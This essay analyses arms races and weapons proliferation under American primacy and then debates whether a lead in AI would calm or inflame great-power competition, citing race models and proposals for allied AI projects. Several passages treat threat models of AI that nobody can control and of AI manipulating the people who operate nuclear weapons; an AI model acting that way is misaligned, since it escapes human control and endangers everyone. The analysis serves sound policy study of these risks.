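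American naval superiority could not stop every missile sale. In December 2002 a Spanish warship working with the United States boarded a vessel carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen. The United States released the cargo because it had no legal grounds to seize the missiles. The UN Security Council banned North Korean missile exports only after the nuclear test of 2006, and by then many of North Korea's customers could make missiles themselves.

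Iran began its missile programme during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, because Iraq was firing Scuds at its cities and sanctions kept it from buying modern aircraft. After 1991 the missiles also gave Iran a way to threaten American bases that its old aircraft could not reach. In 2022 an American general estimated that Iran had more than 3,000 ballistic missiles, the largest stock in the Middle East.

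Eastern European countries scrapped their Soviet missiles, UN inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's and Libya gave up its longest-range ones. But the missiles that replaced them were much more accurate, so counting missiles would give too hopeful a picture of the period. If half the missiles of an old type land within 1,000 metres of the target, then on the usual assumption about how they scatter, an army would have to fire 400 for an even chance that at least one lands within 50 metres. If half the missiles of a newer type land within 50 metres, firing one gives the same chance.

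In 1991 Iraq's Scuds were so inaccurate that they were useful mainly for frightening people in cities. In January 2020 Iranian missiles hit individual buildings at an air base in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran, like China, benefited from satellite navigation, which the United States was the first to use in weapons.

Drones spread faster still, and the missile rules covered them poorly. Iran's Shahed-136 can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms, so it falls outside the rules' strictest category. It costs tens of thousands of dollars, while some interceptors used against such drones cost millions. Iran has supplied drones to Russia for its war in Ukraine and to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that has used them against ships and Saudi Arabia.

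The United States also loosened its own export controls. In 2020 it began treating large, slow drones as if they belonged to a less restricted category, partly because Chinese companies were selling to customers it had turned away. Export controls depend on the leading suppliers giving up sales, which is harder when another country is ready to make those sales instead.

This spread fits Monteiro's theory better than the nuclear record does. He expected hostile states to look for unconventional ways to fight a stronger military, and missiles and drones let them strike bases and ships without winning control of the air. But Turkey, a NATO member, also became a major drone exporter, and many buyers wanted drones for civil wars or disputes with neighbours. American superiority explains Iran's interest in these weapons much better than it explains theirs. The United States has also copied Iran.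 In December 2025 it deployed its first squadron of cheap attack drones modelled on the Shahed to the Middle East.

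## Regional arms races during American primacy

The available evidence suggests that regional rivals kept arming against each other under American primacy, mostly for local reasons. There is no complete published count of arms races since 1991, because the standard list stops in 1993 and later datasets either cover a single pair of rivals or count something other than races. Wohlforth expected primacy to matter less for regional rivalries, so their persistence shows the limits of its effects but doesn't show that it had none.

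### Counting races since 1991

The list of arms races by Gibler and colleagues provides almost no evidence about American primacy. Under a rule much like theirs, an arms race counts only if both rivals increase their military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for three years. A race that began in 1992 would be too short to appear on the list.

The political scientist Steven Miller rebuilt the list with newer data for *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* (2025). He kept the 8 percent rule but left out mobilisation for wars already under way, such as China's and Japan's in 1940–44. His data run to 2014 and cover 2,324 confrontations between rivals, 95 of which came after a mutual build-up had begun. About 21 percent of these became wars, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

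These figures cannot show how many arms races occurred. One race may lead to several confrontations, and the figures omit races that led to none, even though American pressure might have prevented confrontation in just those cases. At least one race probably began under American primacy. Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998, after a build-up that arguably started in 1996.

*Arms Technology Data (v1.0)* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records which of 29 kinds of weapon each state used, up to 2023. Researchers could use it to find rivals that acquired the same kind of weapon one after the other, but they would still have to establish why they did.

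Skogstad (2015), in *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era*, measured how closely neighbours' military spending moved together, using data on 124 countries from 1993 to 2008. If all the non-allied countries bordering a state raised their military burdens by 1 percent of GDP, the state would be expected to raise its own by about 0.2 percent of GDP immediately. The estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when it includes all non-allied countries and gives nearer ones more weight, but Skogstad suspects that this larger figure is partly spurious.

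The link between neighbours' military spending stayed fairly constant from year to year, so it did not fade as American primacy continued. The data start too late to show whether it was stronger during the Cold War. A shared cause, such as a rise in the oil price, could also produce the link.

### Arms supplies after the Soviet collapse

Few regional rivals make all their own weapons, so American primacy could also have affected them through their suppliers. During the Cold War, both superpowers gave arms to friendly governments or sold them on easy terms. Carter (2019), in *Great Power, Arms, and Alliances*, argues that great powers do this to gain influence and worry less about the risks when a competitor is doing the same. In data from 1950 to 2007, he finds that the arms trade grows with great-power competition. The trade peaked in the 1980s and reached a low in the early 2000s, when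 the United States had no serious competitor.

This is some of the best evidence that the change in the balance of power after 1991 reduced regional arming. But the reduction may have had more to do with the loss of the Soviet Union as a supplier than with American dominance. Moscow could no longer afford to arm countries such as Syria, Vietnam, Cuba, Ethiopia and Angola. In Afghanistan, the two superpowers agreed in September 1991 to stop supplying the warring sides from January 1992.

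Russia turned to customers who could pay, and China became the most important new one. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that China was among the world's ten largest arms importers in every five-year period from 1996–2000 to 2016–20. China has since dropped out of the top ten because it makes more of its own weapons. American companies found buyers in the Gulf after the 1991 war showed what their weapons could do. Saudi Arabia ordered 72 F-15 fighters in 1992.

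Regional differences are still large. In 2021–25 the Middle East received 26 percent of the world's arms imports and sub-Saharan Africa received 2.2 percent. These shares measure the military value of all the weapons received, whether bought or given as aid.

The United States' share of world arms exports rose from 36 percent in 2016–20 to 42 percent in 2021–25, even though its share of military spending has fallen. Russia's share of exports fell from 21 to 6.8 percent over the same period. These shifts should give Washington more influence over regional rivals, provided that they can't easily buy arms elsewhere.

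### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947. American pressure helped postpone their nuclear tests. In December 1995 American satellites detected preparations at India's test site, and the American ambassador persuaded the Indian government to stop. In 1998 India hid its preparations better, and announced five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May. Bill Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid if Pakistan did not test, but Pakistan announced six explosions on 28 and 30 May.

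Pakistan's nuclear tests were clearly a response to India's, but India had several motives for testing. In a letter to Clinton, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee cited the threat from China before the one from Pakistan. His party had also promised voters nuclear weapons, and many Indian officials feared that the test ban treaty of 1996, which the United States had promoted, would soon make testing too difficult. American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons may therefore have delayed India's tests and then hastened them.

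In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. President Clinton refused to back Pakistan and on 4 July pressed Prime Minister Sharif to withdraw. The fighting ended within weeks, but the arming continued, and India's next budget raised defence spending by 28 percent before adjusting for inflation.

Action and reaction between India and Pakistan are easier to see in their weapons than in their budgets. After a long military standoff in 2001–02, Indian officers developed plans for fast, limited attacks across the border. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, and said it was meant to deter such attacks. In 2017 Pakistan tested a missile designed to carry several warheads, which it presented as an answer to Indian missile defences.

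Pakistan spent roughly 6 percent of GDP on its military in 1990, about twice India's share. By 2025 it spent 2.9 percent, against India's 2.3 percent. SIPRI estimates that Indian spending grew by 39 percent between 2016 and 2025 and Pakistani spending by 19 percent. India now spends almost eight times as much as Pakistan. *The conventional arms race between India and Pakistan* (Bluth and Lee, 2019) describes the race as a game with "only one side in full force". Pakistan has kept up in nuclear weapons, however, with about 170 warheads in January 2025 to India's 180.

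Even the older evidence of a spending race between India and Pakistan is disputed. The political scientist Ido Oren proposed in 1994 that hostility between the two countries explained their military budgets, and in his analysis the apparent race disappeared. The events of 2025 fit that view. In May the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. India then raised its budget for buying military aircraft to 50 percent above the original plan, and Pakistan ordered aircraft and missiles from China. Both were reacting to the fighting, not necessarily to each other's purchases.

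Donald Trump announced the May 2025 ceasefire between India and Pakistan, though India insisted that the two armies had arranged it. The United States has less influence over the weapons the two countries buy. China supplied 80 percent of Pakistan's arms imports in 2021–25. India's main suppliers were Russia, France and Israel, although Russia's share had fallen to 40 percent from 70 percent a decade earlier. George and colleagues attribute India's imports to tension with China as well as Pakistan, so part of India's build-up would continue even if Pakistan disarmed.

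### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey are both NATO members, so the American guarantee covers them against outsiders. It does little to protect them from each other, and they dispute islands, airspace and the future of Cyprus. The end of the Cold War brought both countries more weapons. A 1990 treaty limited the number of tanks in central Europe, and rather than scrap all their surplus tanks, the United States and other allies passed hundreds on to each country.

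In January 1996 Greece and Turkey almost fought over a pair of uninhabited islets in the Aegean. American officials persuaded them to pull back. That November Greece announced an arms programme worth about $17 billion over five years, after Turkey had announced a larger one.

Nioutsikos and colleagues find that, on their loosest measure, mutual build-ups by Greece and Turkey cover most of the years from 1957 to 2016. The two countries had 28 military disputes in that time. About half began during a mutual build-up as measured by total spending, and 70 to 80 percent did as measured by spending per soldier. But economists who tested whether each country reacted to the other found signs of a race only from 1960 to the mid-1980s, and clearer signs that Greece was reacting to Turkey than the reverse.

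Recent spending also looks one-sided, with Greece arming against Turkey and Turkey arming mostly for other purposes. Turkish military spending rose by 94 percent between 2016 and 2025, which SIPRI attributes to operations in Iraq, Somalia and Syria and, above all, to investment in Turkey's own arms industry. Greek spending rose by 35 percent, but it went from 2.6 to 3.0 percent of GDP while Turkey's fell to 1.9 percent. After a naval standoff with Turkey in 2020, Greece ordered French fighters and frigates, and its arms imports in 2021–25 were almost four times those of the previous five years.

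Financial pressure did more than American diplomacy to slow the Greek build-up. Greece cut its military budget deeply during the debt crisis that began in 2009, although the American guarantee had not changed. The United States has also lost influence over Turkey. It expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey's main arms suppliers are now Germany, Spain and Italy.

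### Armenia and Azerbaijan

Of the five rivalries considered here, the one between Armenia and Azerbaijan had the least American involvement. By 1994 Armenian forces had won control of Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan, and the territory around it. Azerbaijan rebuilt its army with oil money, and by 2011 its president could say that its military budget was larger than Armenia's entire state budget.

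Azerbaijan wanted its land back and would have armed to retake it regardless of what Armenia bought. In Richardson's terms, its build-up came mainly from grievance. Armenia did respond, most visibly by acquiring Russian Iskander missiles, which it paraded in 2016. Russia was Armenia's treaty ally but sold weapons to both sides.

From 1997, the United States co-chaired peace talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan with Russia and France. It guaranteed neither country's security and sold few weapons to either. An American law had also restricted aid to Azerbaijan's government since 1992. In 2020 Azerbaijan won a six-week war with the help of Turkish and Israeli drones. In 2023 it took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

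In August 2025 Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace agreement at the White House. Azerbaijan's military spending as a share of GDP still rose by 1.4 percentage points that year to 6.5 percent, the largest increase of any country except Ukraine. Armenia's was 6.1 percent. Azerbaijan probably set its budget before the agreement, so 2025 is too early to judge the effect of American mediation.

### Iran and the Gulf monarchies

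Judging by their military spending, Iran and Saudi Arabia are hardly in an arms race. Saudi Arabia spent $83.2 billion in 2025, 11 times as much as Iran, and military spending has fallen as a share of GDP in both countries since 2016. But Iran pays for part of its missile and drone programmes with oil revenue that does not appear in its military budget. It also makes most of its own weapons, and received only 0.2 percent of Middle Eastern arms imports in 2021–25, all from Russia.

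American forces protect the Gulf monarchies, but they are also one reason for the Iranian build-up that the monarchies fear. The missiles that Iran built to reach American bases also threaten the countries that host those bases, so the monarchies buy aircraft and air defences. The United Arab Emirates, for example, received air-defence systems from the United States, Israel and South Korea in 2021–25.

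American protection kept military budgets low in Germany and Japan, but not in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia still spent 6.5 percent of GDP on its military in 2025, down from 9.2 percent in 2016. The Gulf monarchies have large oil incomes, and for most of this period they had American bases but no formal promise of defence. They may have bought American weapons partly to keep the United States interested in their security. The United States supplied 77 percent of Saudi arms imports in 2021–25 and 62 percent of Kuwait's.

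Some of this arming was a response to a dispute among American partners rather than to Iran. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain cut off trade and travel with Qatar, which hosts the largest American air base in the region. Qatar then ordered most of the 100 combat aircraft it received in 2021–25, nearly half of them from the United States. The United States therefore armed several sides of the dispute.

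### Algeria and Morocco

Algeria and Morocco have been at odds for decades over Western Sahara. Morocco claims the territory, and Algeria supports its independence movement. In 2006 Algeria ordered aircraft, tanks and air-defence missiles worth about $7.5 billion from Russia, and two years later Morocco ordered 24 American F-16 fighters. Morocco's order looks like a reaction to Algeria's, and George and colleagues name the rivalry as a major reason for both countries' arms imports.

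The race has since become very unequal. Algeria's military spending rose by 89 percent between 2016 and 2025, and its share of GDP rose from 5.7 to 8.8 percent, second only to Ukraine's. Morocco spent $6.3 billion in 2025, a quarter of Algeria's total. Income from gas helps explain the difference. Algeria's recorded arms imports fell by 78 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, but it is secretive about them, and unconfirmed reports of Russian deals suggest its actual imports are higher.

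In December 2020 the United States sided with Morocco in its rivalry with Algeria by recognising Western Sahara as Moroccan, as part of a deal in which Morocco established relations with Israel. The United States and Israel now supply 84 percent of Morocco's arms imports. Algeria broke off relations with Morocco in August 2021. American support may have made Morocco more secure, but it did not calm the rivalry.

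### Did American involvement slow arming?

In the four pairs of regional rivals with data on both arms purchases and buildups, countries that buy more of their weapons from the United States do not tend to build up more slowly, according to figures from SIPRI and George and colleagues. Slower buildups might be expected if closer American involvement restrained rivals.

| Country | Military spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Change in spending, 2024–25 | Change in arms imports, 2016–20 to 2021–25 | American share of arms imports, 2021–25 |
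|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 92.1 | +8.9% | −4% | 15% at most |
| Pakistan | 11.9 | +11% | +66% | Under 5% |
| Greece | 8.4 | +5.6% | +295% | 17% |
| Turkey | 30.0 | +7.2% | −10% | 19% at most |
| Saudi Arabia | 83.2 | +1.4% | −31% | 77% |
| Iran | 7.4 | −5.6% | About −80% | None |
| Algeria | 25.4 | +11% | −78% | 16% at most |
| Morocco | 6.3 | +6.6% | +12% | 60% |

American diplomacy was better at ending crises than at slowing the military build-ups that followed. After the United States helped defuse the Aegean crisis of 1996 and the Kargil war of 1999, Greece and India both announced large increases in military spending. National income seems to affect military spending more than American policy does. The countries with the heaviest military burdens are oil or gas producers and Armenia, whose rival is one of those producers.

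The comparison is weak, however, because Washington chooses where to get involved, just as it chooses its allies. It mediates when a war looks likely and both sides are arming fast, so its involvement could coincide with rapid arming even if it slowed the build-up. The United States also sells the most arms to countries that can afford expensive weapons, and those countries would have large military budgets anyway.

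The five pairs are also well known because they kept arming, so the list omits any rivals that American influence calmed. Hungary and Romania, for instance, had long quarreled over Romania's Hungarian minority. In 1996 they signed a treaty that confirmed their border, largely because both wanted to join NATO. Skogstad found unusually low military spending in Central America, where American influence is strong, but also in sub-Saharan Africa, where it is much weaker.

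A fairer test would use a case where American involvement changed for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. The closest case is the end of American military aid to Pakistan in October 1990. An American law allowed the aid only if the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents certified this every year while they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. The troops left in 1989, and the following year George H. W. Bush declined to do so.

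Pakistan lost 28 F-16s it had ordered when the United States cut off arms supplies, and during the 1990s it acquired missiles from China and missile technology from North Korea. This fits the view that American withdrawal pushes a former partner to arm in other ways. But Pakistan's nuclear programme had triggered the cut-off, and a country with nuclear weapons would have wanted missiles to carry them even if the F-16s had arrived.

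## Arguments that a lead in AI would calm or intensify competition

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could do for the world if all goes well, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei hopes that superiority in AI could give democracies an "eternal 1991". He means a lasting version of the years after the Soviet collapse, in which democracies have the upper hand and authoritarian rivals can't undermine or conquer them. He concedes that the hopes of that period failed, since liberal democracy did not triumph everywhere and free trade did not make China more liberal.

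Under Amodei's "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than fighting "a superior foe". The coalition might then be able to make its lead last.

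The plan combines denial and discouragement with a reward for giving up. After 1991, rewards had some success in Russia and, for eight years, in North Korea, while superiority alone worked less well on China. Amodei compares his reward to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. That programme is a mixed precedent, because it gave Iran its first research reactor.

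Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar bargain in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. But Washington would make this offer just when China had most reason to fear defeat, and Aschenbrenner himself worries about "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects.

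### A lead as time for safety

Amodei's hopes for a lead were more modest by January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks denying chips to authoritarian countries would slow them by a few years at most, because they would eventually make their own. Democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. In his view, laws and industry standards would restrain the race between companies within the democracies.

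The same essay warns that a lead in AI could reinforce itself, because each generation of AI can help to design the next. There were early signs of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Programming is only part of research, but if AI took over the rest, the leading country might pull further ahead every month.

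If a lead is a buffer of a few years, the follower can expect to catch up and has no need to panic, but if the lead grows by itself, the follower has only a short time to act. A lead that grows by itself also makes it harder for the leader to choose to slow down for safety, because it would give up some of that growth.

Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. Amodei wants membership to be attractive and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval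 swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

China would find it hard to join the coalition because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The Chinese government would therefore have to give up tools it uses to stay in power. Amodei wants this condition because he fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent and help leaders of democracies seize power. But a rival is less likely to stop competing if it would have to change how it governs. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would be easier for Beijing to accept.

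### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a lead could make AI development safer. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, set by chance, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

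A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. It doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's capability is greater than the next team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Racing would therefore give the follower slightly less than s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it s × (1 − e). The follower has nothing to gain from racing as long as s is no greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses

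s = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if Δ ÷ e is greater than 1

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without prompting the follower to race. At 0.4, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The follower would get 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) by letting the leader win and slightly less than 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2) by racing, so it holds back. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by holding back and almost 0.4 by racing, so it would race.

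The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Size of the lead | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This supports Amodei's idea of a buffer. When the teams are fully hostile, the leader can spend its entire lead on safety, but no more. When they are less hostile, it can spend more than its lead, because the follower would rather its rival build a safe system than build a dangerous one itself.

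Enmity matters as much as the lead, however. If a policy doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60 percent. Chip controls could increase both. Amodei maintains that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. That is a good reply to the charge that controls cause China to make its own chips, but the controls could still make China more hostile.

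Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all the capabilities that chance could give the teams. If capability can range from 0 to 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, their formula gives these averages:

| Number of teams | Average risk, e = 1 | Average risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 67% | 42% |
| Five | 83% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two fully hostile teams, the risk is 50 percent, compared with 67 percent when both teams' capabilities are known. Teams that can compare themselves often discover that they are close, and a close race is the most dangerous kind. In this example, knowing the gap makes the race safer only if the lead is greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Wohlforth's argument about American primacy relied on rivals knowing how far behind they were,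 but in this model that knowledge is calming only when the lead is large.

The model leaves out much of what governments disagree about. It assigns leads by chance, so it can show what a leader can do with a lead but not whether trying to get one makes a race safer. Followers in the model can't steal the leader's work, sabotage it or start a war. The model also assumes that a team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough.

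### An allied project

Some proposals would create a lead by having the United States and its allies work together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the American government, allied democracies and the main Western AI companies. The partners would share the cost of the largest data centres, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which several allies helped pay for an American-led project. The data centres would be in the United States, and the American government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners.

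Belfield expects the project to have a clear lead because its members are the main or only producers of the most advanced chips. This lead would "reduce pressures to race to beat a competitor" and leave time to test AI systems thoroughly.

Belfield also thinks China would find an allied project less frightening than a purely American one, because Washington would struggle to secretly persuade its allies to join a surprise attack. The partners would also have to tell one another when they planned to train a new system and what risks they had found, and they could share some of this information with China.

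In the model, an allied project reduces the number of teams, and going from five fully hostile teams to two lowers the average risk from 83 to 67 percent. But five teams with enmity of 0.5 also face an average risk of 67 percent, so combining them into two fully hostile blocs would not lower it. The benefit therefore depends on whether China finds the project reassuring, and Belfield gives reasons to expect this but no evidence. A project that brought Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together under American leadership could alarm China, as American forces in the region already do.

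Belfield argues that a rival that could not win could accept American dominance, reach an agreement with the United States, or try to force it to stop with measures ranging from espionage and cyberattacks to blockades and military strikes. Belfield's plan is meant to end in an agreement. One practical problem with the plan is that more partners give spies more opportunities. Another is that strict secrecy can produce false alarms, like the American fear of a "missile gap" in the Cold War. Belfield considers an allied project safer and more peaceful than a private or purely national one, but also the least feasible of the three.

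### Can anyone control the winner's AI?

Amodei and Belfield assume that a leader with enough time could make its AI safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects this assumption in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's first essay. He argues that companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at essentially all mental tasks, than to knowing how to control it.

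Tegmark calls the contest over AGI a "suicide race" because everyone loses if either side builds a system that nobody can control, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also thinks that a Western attempt to win would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then neglect safety. In the model's terms, Tegmark denies that any team can reach a safety level close to s = 1. If the best known methods allow a level of only 0.1, a longer lead helps little unless researchers find better methods.

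Tegmark wants countries to go ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not develop a potentially uncontrollable AGI until they could show, with numbers, that the risk was low enough. Each country would adopt these rules for its own protection. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to follow.

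In a January 2026 essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that powerful AI is simple to build for anyone with enough data and computing power, so if one company refused to build it, others would do so almost as quickly. He also argues that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody has a way to make them stop.

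Tegmark's plan is less vulnerable to this objection than a treaty, because a government doesn't need to trust its rivals to ban something that could destroy it. But the plan works only if both governments believe the danger is real. If the Chinese government thought its engineers could control AGI, it would have a strong reason to build it while the Americans waited.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the dispute depended on whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Amodei takes both seriously and admits that building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian countries are in "genuine tension". If the greater danger is that nobody can control AGI, a lead is valuable only for the time it gives the leader to stop, but if the greater danger is a dictatorship armed with AI, even a careful leader has to stay ahead.

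### Would rivals accept defeat?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a lead in AI would provoke sabotage before it became decisive. They agree that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to overwhelm all the others, so they expect any great power to sabotage a rival's project before it got that far. It might use cyberattacks first and, if those failed, strikes on data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

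If countries that are behind in AI would sabotage the leader to stop it from becoming dominant, a growing lead would make rivals more dangerous. This reverses the pattern in Monteiro's theory of American primacy, in which a strong country attacks a weak one before it can build nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage could calm competition if it persuaded every country to give up trying to dominate. But a government considering sabotage would have to know how close its rival was to a breakthrough, and it would risk war with a nuclear power for what might be only a short delay.

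Amodei proposes stronger security at AI companies and mutual defence within the coalition. These measures would make sabotage harder but would not make a rival less afraid. A country that expected cyberattacks to fail might use military force sooner.

The fear could be especially strong if a lead in AI threatened nuclear deterrence. Amodei argues that democracies should not rely on their nuclear weapons to stop an enemy with much better AI. Such an enemy might find their submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He isn't sure any of this is possible but thinks the stakes are too high to risk it. Chinese and Russian leaders could reason the same way about an American lead. China has already expanded its nuclear arsenal, partly because it fears for its deterrent.

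Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing exposes the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI. They describe several ways the race could lead to war. Governments might let AI make nuclear decisions to save time in a crisis. AI is also harder to count and assess than aircraft or missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. Fear of a sudden change in the balance of power could also make leaders quick to use their weapons.

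Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the threat to nuclear weapons is disputed. Fearon, for example, has argued that countermeasures could protect the weapons even against superintelligence. But in a crisis, a mistaken fear of losing them can be as dangerous as a justified one. Russia faced the same problem in 2006, when analysts disagreed over whether an American first strike could succeed.

They also doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke it. This is their main factual disagreement with Amodei, who thinks authoritarian countries would continue even if democracies stopped. Both could be right if China is investing heavily in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. In that case, American restraint would not stop Chinese AI development, but an American bid for dominance could make it faster and less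 careful.

Much of this argument assumes that AI will be powerful enough to give one country control over the rest, which many experts doubt. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad group who expect AI to take over many jobs but not to let one country defeat all the others. If this group is right, a lead in AI would still be valuable, but rivals would have less reason to surrender or attack. Amadori and colleagues also note that even a country that won the race might not remain stable internally.

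### How long a lead would have to last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that any country can keep a useful lead in AI, because software spreads quickly. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri attacks the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country that gave up safety rules for such a short lead would still face the added risks after losing it.

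This is a strong argument against deregulation but a weaker one against Amodei's plan. A difference in test scores does not show how many months apart two countries are, or how many copies of an AI system each can run. Amodei expects the lead to come from chips, which are much harder to copy than software, and he needs it to last only a few years. He also wants more regulation, and his June 2026 essay calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones. Abiri's evidence counts more strongly against the hope of an "eternal 1991", unless AI begins to improve itself so quickly that followers can't catch up.

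Abiri also disputes the idea that safety slows companies down. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. If the same is true of AI, a country could take precautions without having a lead, and the trade-off between safety and speed in Armstrong and colleagues' model would disappear. But car-makers could sell cleaner cars, whereas six months of testing may only delay an AI system's release.

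The length of the lead also affects how rivals respond. A lead of a few months leaves little time for safety work and encourages followers to keep going, because they are close behind. Several years would allow more safety work but give followers more reason to fear what the leader will do with its advantage. Amodei's buffer would have to be long enough for the leader to make its AI safe, while rivals remained confident that they would not be at its mercy afterward.

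## How a lead in AI differs from the American military lead

The United States has led the world militarily for more than three decades, but its best AI models are only a few months ahead of China's. In December 2026 China's best openly available model was about three months behind the best American model on the market. The American lead in computing power is much larger and harder for a rival to copy. Whether a lead in AI discourages rivals, protects allies, denies rivals the means to compete, provokes them or invites imitation depends partly on whether the gap in models or the gap in computing power matters more.

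### The gap between models

Researchers usually compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run and modify it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

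In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly sold closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. Several of the leading open-weight models since 2024 were also roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

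Moonshot itself was even closer than this suggests, because it began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights and 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Only one closed model scored higher on another general index at the time (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Other tests show a longer gap. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in that comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, while the closed leaders scored 171. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) cautions that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated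 computer networks, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The measured gap between AI models can double depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

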